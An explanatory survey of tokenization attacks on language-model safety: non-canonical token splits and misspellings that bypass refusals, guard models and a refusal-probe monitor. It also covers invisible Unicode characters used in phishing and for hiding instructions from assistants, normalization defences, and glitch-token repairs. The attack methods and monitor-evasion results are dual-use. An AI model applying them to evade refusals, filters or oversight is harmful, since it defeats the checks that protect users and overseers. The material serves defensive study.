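Much of the effect occurs without a search. Random tokenizations of the harmful requests with 21 to 40 extra tokens drew unsafe answers from OLMo in 22.8% of attempts, so an attacker who can submit token numbers doesn't need to see the model's probabilities. The 22.8% is not quite comparable with the 40.0%, which is a share of requests rather than attempts.

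Retokenization can also strengthen other attacks. When requests were embedded in text written to get around refusals, OLMo gave unsafe answers to 12.0% of them, and to 68.0% when the attacker also chose the tokenization. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 4.0% to 25.0%.

The choice of judge affects all of these rates. Wolf and colleagues hand-checked 56 answers that Llama Guard had classified as unsafe. Only 39 (70%) gave harmful help, while nine did not address the request, seven were refusals and one was gibberish. If the same share applied to OLMo's rate of 40.0%, the true rate would be about 28%. The check is only a rough guide, since one person did the labelling and the answers came from an earlier version of the experiment. A second classifier, from the HarmBench project, gave lower rates than Llama Guard in every comparison.

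Small details of the prompt format also affect the measured rate. An earlier version of the study put OLMo's rate at 56.5%. The researchers then found that the public code for the attack had left out two parts of OLMo's chat format, a line break and the marker that opens the model's turn. Correcting both lowered the rate to 40.0%. If Geh and colleagues used the same code for their own tests of OLMo, those scores have the same flaw.

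Geh and colleagues attribute the gap between understanding and refusal to the amount of training. Pretraining covers so much text that a model learns the meaning of many unusual splits, while safety training is short and uses only canonically tokenized prompts. But the length of training can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning is also short, and that is when models learn to answer unusual splits fluently. Perhaps the habit of answering helpfully carries over to new tokenizations more easily than the habit of refusing, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

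None of the attacked models has more than seven billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their tests on OLMo-2-7B, which was also the least robust of the three models on the ordinary benchmarks. A frontier model might recognize a harmful request in any tokenization, but it might also give more useful answers when its refusal fails, so the results for small models don't show whether the risk rises or falls with model size.

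### Random changes of letters

Users can type misspellings into any chat window, unlike non-canonical tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight randomly chosen characters in each of the 200 harmful requests and let the tokenizer split the result as usual. OLMo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 19.5%, about half the rate under the attack on the tokens. An attack that chose up to twenty replacements for their effect raised the rate to 50.0%.

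These tests change the text and the tokens together, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from tokenization. A misspelled request might also avoid a refusal because it looks less like the requests in the safety training. If models read unusual splits as misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, changing the spelling and changing only the token splits may weaken refusals for the same reason.

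Replacing one letter can change several tokens. The toy vocabulary splits "lowest" into "low" and "est". Changing the "s" to "n" gives "low", "e", "n", "t", so three single-letter tokens replace "est". Dropping the whole word would remove two tokens and leave the tokens around it unchanged. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this difference in real tokenizers. At the same corruption rate, replacing characters changed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words, depending on the tokenizer.

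They also measured the effect on nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. If ε is the share of characters or words that the noise affects, the share of the original score that remains is roughly

e^(−kε)

For dropped words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models, while for replaced characters it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At a noise rate of 5%, the models would keep about 93% of their score with dropped words and between 65% and 75% with replaced characters.

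Much of that gap follows from the number of words affected. If each character has a 5% chance of being replaced, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of containing an error. Dropping 23% of the words would leave about 71% of the score, which is within the range for replaced characters, so on average a misspelled word lowers the score about as much as a missing one. The tokenizer matters more for the differences between models. Models that share a tokenizer reacted more similarly to replaced characters than models with different tokenizers, and a model that takes characters as input remained robust.

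Eighteen language models showed the same pattern more weakly, with a spread between their curves of 2.0% for dropped words and 4.8% for replaced characters. Tao and colleagues did not test refusals or safety classifiers, so their work suggests why a few wrong letters can disturb a model so much but doesn't measure the safety risk.

### Guard models and families of tokenizers

Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Geh and colleagues tested two of them on the tokenizations they had chosen to weaken the refusals of a chat model with the same tokenizer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard classified as safe. Malicious and Masterkey are two more collections of harmful requests.

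| Guard and request set | Canonical | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, AdvBench | 3.27% | 16.15% |
| LlamaGuard, Malicious | 9.00% | 16.00% |
| LlamaGuard, Masterkey | 33.33% | 55.56% |
| ShieldGemma, AdvBench | 53.27% | 63.27% |
| ShieldGemma, Malicious | 79.00% | 86.00% |
| ShieldGemma, Masterkey | 80.00% | 86.67% |

LlamaGuard missed about five times as many AdvBench requests when their tokenization changed from the canonical one, although nobody had chosen the new tokenizations for their effect on it. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the requests even with the canonical tokenization, so tokenization was not its main problem. The usual threshold of 50% may be too high for this model.

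In this test, the guards received the attacker's token numbers. If they had received the rejoined text instead, their rates would have stayed at the level in the first column. The result therefore applies to products that pass the same token sequence to both the chatbot and the guard. A developer might do this to save computation when the two share a tokenizer.

Attacks that change the text don't need that access, and the tokenizer may affect how well they work. In experiments published in June 2025, classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable to small changes in the text, while those with Unigram tokenizers were not. However, *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) reported failures in a guard model that uses Unigram.

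The two results are compatible, because one method can fail against one Unigram classifier while a different method works against another. Finished classifiers also differ in their training data, size and design, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Chester's cases are a few handmade examples with no success rate. They show that Unigram doesn't guarantee protection, but they can't establish how often a classifier that uses it fails.

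A better test is to train similar models with different tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) does this with language models, though not with safety classifiers. The most robust model, whose 32,000-entry vocabulary came entirely from English text, lost 17% of its score on average across changes to text in several languages. A model that reads bytes did better than nine of the others but needed more tokens for the same text. The size and contents of a vocabulary matter as well as the method used to build it, so a developer can't judge a filter's robustness from its tokenization method alone.

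### A refusal probe under attack

Wolf and colleagues trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, using OLMo-2-7B's last-layer state at the prompt's last token. All the training prompts were tokenized canonically. They trained a second probe to sort the harmful prompts into six topics, such as malware and fraud. They then applied both probes to 63 new harmful prompts in three tokenizations.

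| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Used as a monitor, the refusal probe would have caught every canonical request but only 20 of the 63 attacked ones (32%). With so few prompts, that percentage is uncertain by about 12 points either way. The random tokenizations account for more than half of the drop.

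Under attack, the topic probe still beat the 35% accuracy it would get by always naming the largest topic, so the model's state held a good deal of information about the subject of the requests. The probe also did no worse than with random splits of the same depth. But the attack removed more of the signal that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers than random splits did. The attack therefore did not work by making the whole prompt harder to understand.

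To test whether the missing signal causes the unsafe answers, Wolf and colleagues took the average difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless prompts and added it while the model answered the 80 requests on which the attack had succeeded. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and the rate of unsafe answers fell to 5.0%. Adding a random change of the same size left the rate at 92.5%. The part of the model that produces refusals was evidently still working but had not received the signal that triggers it. The intervention also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts, so it is more useful for explaining the failure than for preventing it.

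The probe and the refusal depend on the same signal, so an attack that suppresses it can make the model comply and also keep the probe from flagging the request. A separate classifier that reads the rejoined text doesn't share this weakness.

The experiment leaves open how well a better probe would do. The model's state at the last token of a prompt reflects whether the model is about to refuse more than it reflects whether the request is harmful. A probe that averages over all the tokens, like the simplest one that Kramár and colleagues describe, might detect harmfulness at other tokens. The topic probe is not a ready substitute for a harmfulness probe, because it learned only to distinguish harmful requests from one another, and a question about how to remove malware has the same topic as a request to write it.

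Wolf and colleagues argue that the attack erases the refusal signal instead of moving it somewhere the probe doesn't measure. Their evidence is that a newly trained probe did no better on the original model. But they trained the new probe on canonical prompts too, so it couldn't have learned how the signal appears in other tokenizations.

Ordinary testing would give little warning of the failure. In an earlier run of the attack, the probe's score on the canonical prompt and the model's tendency to refuse that prompt each predicted which requests would get an unsafe answer only about as well as chance.

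## Invisible characters in deployed filters, and cleaning text before filtering

Most of the attacks on refusals in these experiments need a service that accepts token numbers. Invisible characters are part of the text, so anyone can send them in an ordinary email. In early 2026, senders of loan offers used them in more than a million messages a day.

### A phishing campaign with split words

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), which Microsoft published on September 3, describes a phishing campaign. The emails advertised business loans and credit lines, a common lure for stealing money or passwords. The senders put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". The words looked normal on the screen, but a filter searching for them would not find them.

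The character comes from the Tags block of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The block contains invisible copies of the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. It was designed to label the language of a text and is now largely obsolete. In 2025 it became well known among security researchers as a way to hide instructions from people. A person sees an ordinary web page or email, while an AI assistant that receives the raw text may decode the invisible letters and follow the instructions they spell out. Microsoft found the loan offers while searching emails for such hidden instructions, but the offers it sampled contained none.

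The search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages per weekday, peaking on February 26, and almost none on weekends. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March, and it dropped sharply after May 15. Senders with finance-themed domain names accounted for about 96% of the matched messages.

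Microsoft reports that its email protection flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on noticing the invisible characters. Some of these layers check the reputation of the sender, the links and the network address, so changing the spelling of a word does not affect them. The figure is good evidence for using several kinds of filter together. However, 1% of the peak day's volume would still be 23,700 messages, and Microsoft does not say how many messages reached an inbox.

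The figure also doesn't show whether the invisible characters helped the senders, because Microsoft doesn't provide a comparison with the same messages without the characters. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform the senders used, says it ran such a comparison on its own moderation system and got the same verdicts for both versions. But both versions may have passed, since the platform did deliver the campaign's emails. The campaign began before the senders adopted the trick and continued after they dropped it, so the campaign evidently didn't depend on it.

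Even a filter without a tokenizer can fail on these words. "Funding" has seven characters and the altered word has eight, so a rule that looks for the exact string finds no match. Spammers have split words with zero-width spaces for years for the same reason. Microsoft suggests that trained classifiers were the more valuable target, because a tokenizer might split the altered word into "fun", something unfamiliar, and "ding". This is plausible because the invisible character takes up four bytes, and a BPE tokenizer that has never merged those bytes with letters cannot produce its usual token for "funding". WordPiece could turn the whole word into a single "unknown" token if the character is not in its vocabulary and no earlier step removes it.

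Microsoft did not publish any classifier's scores for the two versions of a message, though, and trained classifiers were among the layers that flagged the campaign. The campaign is strong evidence that people use invisible characters against real filters, but we can learn little from it about tokenization.

### Cleaning a word step by step

Microsoft's main advice to defenders is to "normalize before you match". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms of a text. Two, NFC and NFD, handle characters that can be encoded in more than one way. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. NFC combines the letter and accent, while NFD separates them. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, do the same but also replace compatibility characters, such as circled digits, superscripts and extra-wide letters, with their ordinary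 equivalents.

Suppose an email contains the word "office" with three changes. The "o" is a Cyrillic letter, the "ffi" is a ligature (one character that looks like three joined letters), and a zero-width space comes before the "c". The table shows how a defender could clean the word.

| Step | Characters in the word | Number of characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cyrillic o, ffi ligature, zero-width space, c, e | 5 | 10 |
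| Apply NFKC | Cyrillic o, f, f, i, zero-width space, c, e | 7 | 10 |
| Remove ignorable characters | Cyrillic o, f, f, i, c, e | 6 | 7 |
| Replace look-alike letters | o, f, f, i, c, e | 6 | 6 |

All four versions look nearly the same to a person, but a keyword rule for "office" matches only the last. The first step increases the character count and the second reduces it, so a filter can't detect such changes from word length alone.

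NFKC replaces the ligature but leaves the zero-width space, because that character is not a variant of any other. The second step uses the Unicode property "default ignorable", which marks characters that software should not display if it doesn't support them, including the zero-width space and the whole Tags block. Many of these characters have ordinary uses. A soft hyphen in "therapist", for example, marks a place where the word may break at the end of a line, and is otherwise invisible.

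A developer who applied only NFKC would therefore still miss the altered "funding". Unicode also defines toNFKC_CaseFold, which applies NFKC, removes ignorable characters and removes case differences. It would reduce the altered word from eight characters to the usual seven. It would not repair a word split by a no-break space, which spammers also use, because NFKC turns that character into an ordinary space.

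The order of the steps matters. If an ignorable character is between an "e" and its accent, removing it puts them next to each other, and the program has to normalize again to get a single "é". Joining two pieces of text can cause the same problem. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with an accent, both can be in NFC while the combined text is not. Software that assembles a prompt from parts should therefore clean the finished prompt, even if it has already cleaned every part.

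### Comparing look-alike letters

No normalization form changes a Cyrillic "o" into a Latin one, because they are different letters. The same is true of the Latin "B" and the Greek capital beta, which look alike but have different lowercase forms, "b" and "β". A program that replaced every look-alike would corrupt ordinary Greek and Russian text.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) offers a way to compare strings without changing the text itself. A program computes a "skeleton" for each string and treats two strings as confusable if their skeletons are the same. For text that runs from left to right, the program

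1. separates letters from their accents (NFD),
2. removes default ignorable characters,
3. replaces each character with a representative of the characters that look like it, and
4. applies NFD again.

The standard gives the example of "scope" in Latin letters and a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks the same. The Latin string is five bytes long and the Cyrillic one is ten, but both have the skeleton "scope".

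Skeletons are suitable only for comparison. The digit 1 looks like a lowercase L, so the skeleton of "11" is "ll". A developer must therefore also compute the skeleton of every word on the blocklist. These skeletons must be recomputed after each Unicode update, because the table of look-alikes can change.

The table also conflicts with NFKC on 31 of its roughly 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One is the long s of old printing, which NFKC turns into "s" and the table turns into "f". If "sale" is written with a long s, a program that applies NFKC first gets "sale", but one that computes the skeleton directly gets "fale" and misses the word. A filter can avoid this problem by checking both results.

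A program can also look for words that mix alphabets. This catches "paypal" with one Cyrillic "a" and would catch the altered "office", but it misses the imitation of "scope", which is entirely Cyrillic. The program can instead check whether a word has any look-alike in another alphabet, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this test flags many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. Context can help identify the legitimate ones. For example, a Cyrillic word that looks like "circle" is normal in a web address that ends in Cyrillic letters, but a browser might warn the user if the address ends in ".com".

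### Giving the filter and the reader the same text

Cleaning can create a new gap if only one component receives the cleaned text. SEI's *Perform any string modifications before validation*, a rule for secure programming, illustrates this with an example from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*. A gateway that blocks the word "delete" receives it with an invalid character in the middle, finds no match and lets the text through. A later program removes the character, which restores the forbidden word after the only check. The Unicode Consortium has not maintained *Unicode Security Considerations* since 2014, and newer standards replace parts of it, but the example still applies to any system that cleans text after filtering it.

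The opposite mistake, cleaning only the filter's copy of the text, is more dangerous for an AI assistant. Suppose a filter removes invisible characters from its copy of an email, finds nothing wrong, and passes the original to the assistant. If the email contains instructions in invisible letters, the filter never checks them, but the assistant can still read them. The table compares the arrangements for a keyword filter in front of a chatbot.

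| Filter receives | Chatbot receives | Banned word split by an invisible character | Instructions in invisible letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Filter misses the word | Filter may miss them; chatbot may follow them |
| Cleaned | Original | Filter finds the word | Filter never receives them; chatbot may follow them |
| Original | Cleaned | Filter misses the word; chatbot receives it intact | Cleaning removes them before the chatbot |
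| Cleaned | Cleaned | Filter finds the word | Cleaning removes them before both |

Only the last arrangement solves both problems. Microsoft likewise recommends that developers apply the same cleaning to emails before an AI assistant receives them.

If a person will read the text, a filter can check what that person will see. Microsoft's email protection can take a picture of a message and extract the text from the picture, so the filter gets "funding" without the invisible character. But the picture doesn't show instructions written in invisible letters, so this method can't replace cleaning for an assistant that receives the raw text.

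### Meanings that cleaning can change

Some languages need invisible characters for correct spelling. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two neighboring letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a six-letter word that means "names of". With a non-joiner before the last two letters, it means "a letter". A program that removes all ignorable characters turns the second word into the first, and the chatbot then has only the context to indicate the right meaning. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner. In Sinhala, the first syllable of "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without a zero-width joiner, which does the opposite of a non-joiner.

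Emoji depend on invisible characters too. Some combine several symbols with joiners, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales use the same Tags block as the phishing campaign. The Welsh flag consists of a black flag, five invisible letters ("gbwls") and an invisible end marker. Removing the tags turns all three flags into the same plain black flag.

NFKC can change the meaning of a text even in English. It turns "2⁵", which equals 32, into "25", so a chatbot that receives only the cleaned text may solve the wrong problem. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

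A developer can reduce this damage by lightly cleaning the text, for example by removing stray invisible characters, and giving the result to both the filter and the chatbot. The filter can then check that text along with two more heavily altered copies that only it uses, one in NFKC and one for comparing skeletons. The chatbot still receives "2⁵", and the filter has checked exactly the text that the chatbot will read. The extra copies require more computation and cause more false alarms, because each one is another chance for an accidental match.

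Light cleaning requires a rule for which invisible characters are out of place. For usernames and similar identifiers, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* lists where joiners and non-joiners are allowed. A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and both characters may appear in certain groups of consonants in Indic scripts. Neither is allowed inside an English word. A filter could apply these rules to ordinary text, with an exception for emoji. The rules are imperfect because most of the sequences they allow in Tamil look the same with and without the invisible character.

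Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, propose a broader definition for the Unicode standard that counts a tag character as misplaced unless it belongs to a valid emoji. This would keep the Welsh flag and catch the altered "funding". They want software to display misplaced characters as a visible symbol, such as an empty box, so a recipient of the loan offers would have seen boxes in the middle of words. But a single zero-width space inside "office" doesn't meet any of their criteria, so a filter would need another rule for it. The draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026), a summary of changes in the current version, mentions new requirements for variation selectors, which are invisible characters that change the appearance of the character before them. It doesn't mention any for tag characters.

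### False alarms and lost evidence

Invisible characters are also a useful warning sign, because ordinary email rarely contains tag characters. Microsoft's first search matched every message with a tag character, and its false alarms all contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji. After Microsoft excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from email-security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing such messages.

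How much a match means therefore depends on whether a campaign is under way. About 96% of the matches belonged to the campaign while it was running, but most of the matches from the same search before it started were harmless. A sudden rise in matches is stronger evidence than a single match. A single match is a reason to look more closely at a message, but not to block it automatically.

A system that removes invisible characters and discards the original loses this evidence. The cleaned "funding" is identical to the word in an honest bank's email, and nobody can later count how many messages contained invisible characters. Microsoft used these characters to find the emails, then linked them to a campaign that another security company, Fortra, had already documented. The safest order is to record which unusual characters a message contains, store the original where the chatbot can't read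 it, and then clean the text. Storing the originals of private messages gives the operator more sensitive data to protect. Recording only the number and positions of the removed characters would preserve much of the signal with less data.

### Misspellings and unusual token splits

Normalization cannot repair a misspelling. Ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation belong to ASCII, a set of 128 characters that none of the four normalization forms changes. The misspelling "offcie" therefore stays the same after cleaning. A person can easily recognize the word, but Unicode has no rule that connects it to "office", because both strings contain valid characters and differ only in their order.

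Skeletons help with only a few visible changes. The skeleton of "off1ce", written with the digit 1, is "offlce", with a lowercase L. It doesn't match "office" because the table groups the digit 1 with lowercase L and uppercase I, but not with lowercase "i". For visible imitations such as "MICROS0FT", with a zero for the second "O", the Unicode Consortium suggests that security-conscious software test for known cases explicitly. A blocklist can include common variants, but each word has many possible misspellings.

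A spelling corrector could cover more of them, but it has to guess what the writer meant. It may turn an unusual surname or a variable name in code into a banned word, and the corrected text may not match what the chatbot would have understood. Developers can also train a classifier on misspelled text, which leaves the input unchanged.

Normalization doesn't change unusual token splits either, because the text itself is already clean. A service that accepts token IDs can remove such a split by tokenizing the cleaned text again and giving the model the new tokens. If it uses the cleaned text only for its filter, and gives the model the user's original tokens, the unusual split remains.

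## Trials of repairs for glitch tokens

A repair for a glitch token has to change either how the model processes the token or which tokens the model receives for the same text. Cleaning the text can't repair a token like "fortawesome", because the string contains nothing to normalize, and tokenizing it again returns the same badly learned token, which is its canonical tokenization.

### Deleting merge rules

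The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, which splits the text into smaller and perhaps better-learned pieces. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues tried this on two models by deleting the last merge of every glitch token at once. They then retokenized every vocabulary entry with the remaining rules and repeated their tests of repetition, spelling and length.

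| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| Vocabulary that fails a test, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Vocabulary that fails a test, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

In Llama, the deletion fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones. Normal tokens outnumber glitch tokens almost five to one in this vocabulary, so the deletion can break more tokens than it fixes even if it fixes a much higher share of glitch tokens than it breaks of normal ones.

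The damage comes from how BPE builds long tokens. As *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) explains, a tokenizer can produce a token only if it can also produce the two pieces that merge into it. Qwen's tokenizer forms the glitch token "rastructure" as a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails a test on a word it used to handle correctly.

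The toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" shows how deleting an unused token's merge rule can make tokenization worse. A model trained on that corpus never receives "lo", so a developer might delete its rule. But the tokenizer forms "low" by merging "lo" and "w". Without the rule, it splits "low", a well-learned token, into "l", "o" and "w", and the model never received "l" or "o" in training.

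Deleting more rules doesn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues also removed the rules for the pieces of each glitch token, and then the rules for the pieces of those pieces. The share of glitch tokens fixed went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then 37.84% in Llama, and from 40.73% to 44.23% and then 38.61% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew with each step in both models.

Other methods of trimming a vocabulary avoid this damage. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) removes only tokens that no other merge depends on, starting with the rarest. This protects "Infrastructure", but "rastructure" must then stay as long as "Infrastructure" does. *Pruned BPE* (2026) keeps every merge rule and splits unwanted intermediate tokens only after all merging is done. "Infrastructure" would form as usual, and any "rastructure" left at the end would be split. The method fills the freed places in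 the vocabulary with new tokens, so it suits models that are not yet trained.

### Repairs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) correct a model's activations, the numbers its neurons compute while it processes a prompt. They found that glitch tokens and normal tokens produce different activations, with the largest differences in the later layers. Their program first records the activations for a random tenth of the normal tokens, then looks for neurons that are active for more than 99% of these tokens and neurons that are active for none. When the model processes a known glitch token, the program raises the activations of the first group and reduces those of the second.

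Across five models, this correction let the models repeat 50.06% of their glitch tokens correctly. It may remove interference but is unlikely to supply letters that a model never learned, because a neuron that is active for nearly every normal token carries little information about any particular one.

The correction also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 45.3% to 41.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 repetition exercises lowered it to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The size of the loss evidently depends on how a developer fine-tunes, because *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports a drop of only about four points after fine-tuning the same model on glitch tokens.

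GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* by Tang and colleagues, blends a glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens, without any training. In the version that the *GlitchPatch* study tested, the program tries one to ten neighbors and eleven mixing weights, and keeps the original embedding if no blend passes its tests. The edited model runs as fast as before. However, if the model uses a single embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

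GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, called an adapter, to some of the later layers. If W is a table of weights in one of these layers, the repaired model uses

W′ = W + g · A · B

A and B are two narrow tables that the developer trains while W stays fixed. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. The switch g is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. When g is 0, the model works exactly as it did without the adapter. When g is 1, the adapter acts on every token in the prompt, including the normal ones.

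On the five models from the GlitchProber study, Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.88%, ranging from 69.38% for Gemma-2b to 94.80% for Mistral-7B. Their adapter slowed Llama 2 from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second, while a simple version of GlitchProber slowed it to 11.8. But they trained and tested the adapter on the same glitch tokens, with the same wording of the question. It may have learned the right reply to one request rather than what each token contains, in which case it would help less when a user puts the token in a different sentence.

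### How GlitchPatch chooses a new split

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces each glitch token it can repair with a non-canonical tokenization from a table prepared in advance. It does not change the model or the tokenizer.

To build the table, a program first finds all the ways to write the glitch token's string with normal tokens. If "revolution" were a glitch token in the made-up vocabulary with nine tokenizations of the word, eight alternatives would remain. A replacement may add at most eight tokens, which rules out the split into single letters because it adds nine. If "ol" were a glitch token too, the program would discard every split that contains it, leaving three candidates.

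Longer strings can have more than fifty alternatives, and testing each one thoroughly would take too long. The program therefore asks the model three short questions about each piece, and three about each pair of neighboring pieces, and records how often it fails. Write f for that share of failures and Δ for the number of tokens that the split adds. The program ranks the splits by

J = Σ f(piece) + 0.5 · Σ f(pair) + 0.02 · Δ

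and keeps the eight with the lowest J. The pair term matters because two pieces that the model handles well separately may confuse it together. Without this term, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B was 81.73% instead of 87.50%.

The eight finalists then go through complete tests. Each one has to pass three check questions, one each on repetition, spelling and length. The program scores the survivors with twelve more questions, using the formula

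U = N_fix/m − κ · N_reg/m₊ − λ · Δ/B

Here m is the number of questions (12), and m₊ is the number the model answers correctly with the original glitch token. N_fix is the number of wrong answers that the split corrects, and N_reg is the number of right answers that it spoils. B is the limit of eight added tokens. The weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02, so spoiling a right answer counts against a split at least twice as much as correcting a wrong one counts in its favor, while length has little influence.

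Suppose the model gets four of the twelve questions right with the original token. One split adds three tokens, corrects six answers and spoils one. Another adds four tokens, corrects five answers and spoils none. Their scores are

6/12 − 2 · 1/4 − 0.02 · 3/8 ≈ −0.01

5/12 − 2 · 0/4 − 0.02 · 4/8 ≈ 0.41

The program picks the second split, although it corrects fewer answers. If no split scores above 0.05, the glitch token stays as it is. The formula doesn't work if the model fails all twelve questions with the original token, because m₊ is then zero. GlitchPatch leaves such tokens unrepaired. They are among the worst glitch tokens, but they made up only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

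The program then tests the winning split on four new questions, and it must pass all of them. If it fails any, the program keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, since testing more candidates would give a poor split more chances to pass by luck. The final evaluation uses another set of questions. In Qwen3.8-27B, 89.2% of glitch tokens received a replacement and 87.5% passed the final evaluation, so few splits succeeded only on the questions that selected them. But all these sets cover repetition, spelling and length, so passing them all doesn't show that the model also understands the word.

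The tokenizer splits the user's prompt as usual. A program then looks up each token number in the table and swaps any glitch token for its listed replacement. "Infrastructure" remains one token because the substitution happens after all merging. The program goes through the prompt once and then passes the new sequence to the model. When one request in ten contained a listed token, responses took 0.065% longer on average.

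GlitchPatch succeeds mostly because it chooses a split separately for each token. Tang and colleagues also tried replacing every glitch token by a fixed rule, again after tokenization, in three models. Undoing the last merge fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same models.

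### The comparison on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four repairs on the ten models from their vocabulary scan. The table gives averages over these models, except that the number of normal tokens broken is a total. The last column shows the average accuracy of five of the models on the earlier tasks of copying sentences, answering questions about names and completing code.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Vocabulary still failing | Accuracy on text with glitch tokens |
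|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 14.88% | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 11.37% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 6.30% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter | 70.73% | 713 | 4.53% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers at the input | 85.10% | 0 | 2.27% | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch could not break any normal tokens in this test, which presents one vocabulary entry at a time. Normal tokens aren't in its table, so the model receives the same input as before. The other repairs also did little damage. GlitchCleaner broke the most normal tokens, but these were fewer than one in 2,000 of the about 1.58 million in the ten vocabularies.

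Repairing a glitch token could still impair how a model handles the normal words next to it. Tang and colleagues tested this by asking three models a total of 1,500 questions about the text surrounding a glitch token. GlitchPatch made seven right answers wrong and corrected six wrong ones. GlitchProber, which adjusts activations during processing, made 16 right answers wrong and corrected five.

GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner did much worse here than in the studies that introduced them. The stricter definition of a glitch token doesn't explain this, because the averages were even lower when Tang and colleagues counted only failures of repetition (22.9% and 68.3%). For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09% for GlitchCleaner, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%. The gap could come from an adapter that has learned to answer one particular question,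 a different set of glitch tokens, or a less careful adaptation of a rival method. The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

Accuracy on longer text is better evidence of practical value than the fix rates, because the longer-text tasks differ from the ones GlitchPatch uses to choose its splits. Accuracy improved on all three tasks in all five models, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. Some of these errors come from tokens without a replacement, and others may have nothing to do with glitch tokens.

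GlitchPatch also improved the model's predictions of the text after a glitch token. Tang and colleagues measured the loss on the next 32 tokens, which were the same with and without the repair, and found that GlitchPatch lowered it by 3.8% on average.

GlitchPatch makes almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks, because glitch tokens are rare there. Across four benchmarks and ten models, it changed the input for 489 questions. This corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

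### Unsafe answers after a repair

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. In the *GlitchPatch* study's own test, GlitchPatch reduced the rate from 23.4% to 6.1%. The starting rates differ so much that comparing the final rates can't show which repair is safer.

The *GlitchPatch* study did, however, apply all four repairs to the same requests.

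| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit fixed fewer glitch tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented more unsafe answers. Whether a model can repeat a token, spell it and give its length is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the token still disturbs the model's refusals. A developer who wants a repair for safety reasons has to test refusals directly.

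The test drew its tokens at random, but an attacker can look for tokens that a repair missed. GlitchPatch left 3,681 glitch tokens unfixed in Qwen3.8-27B alone.

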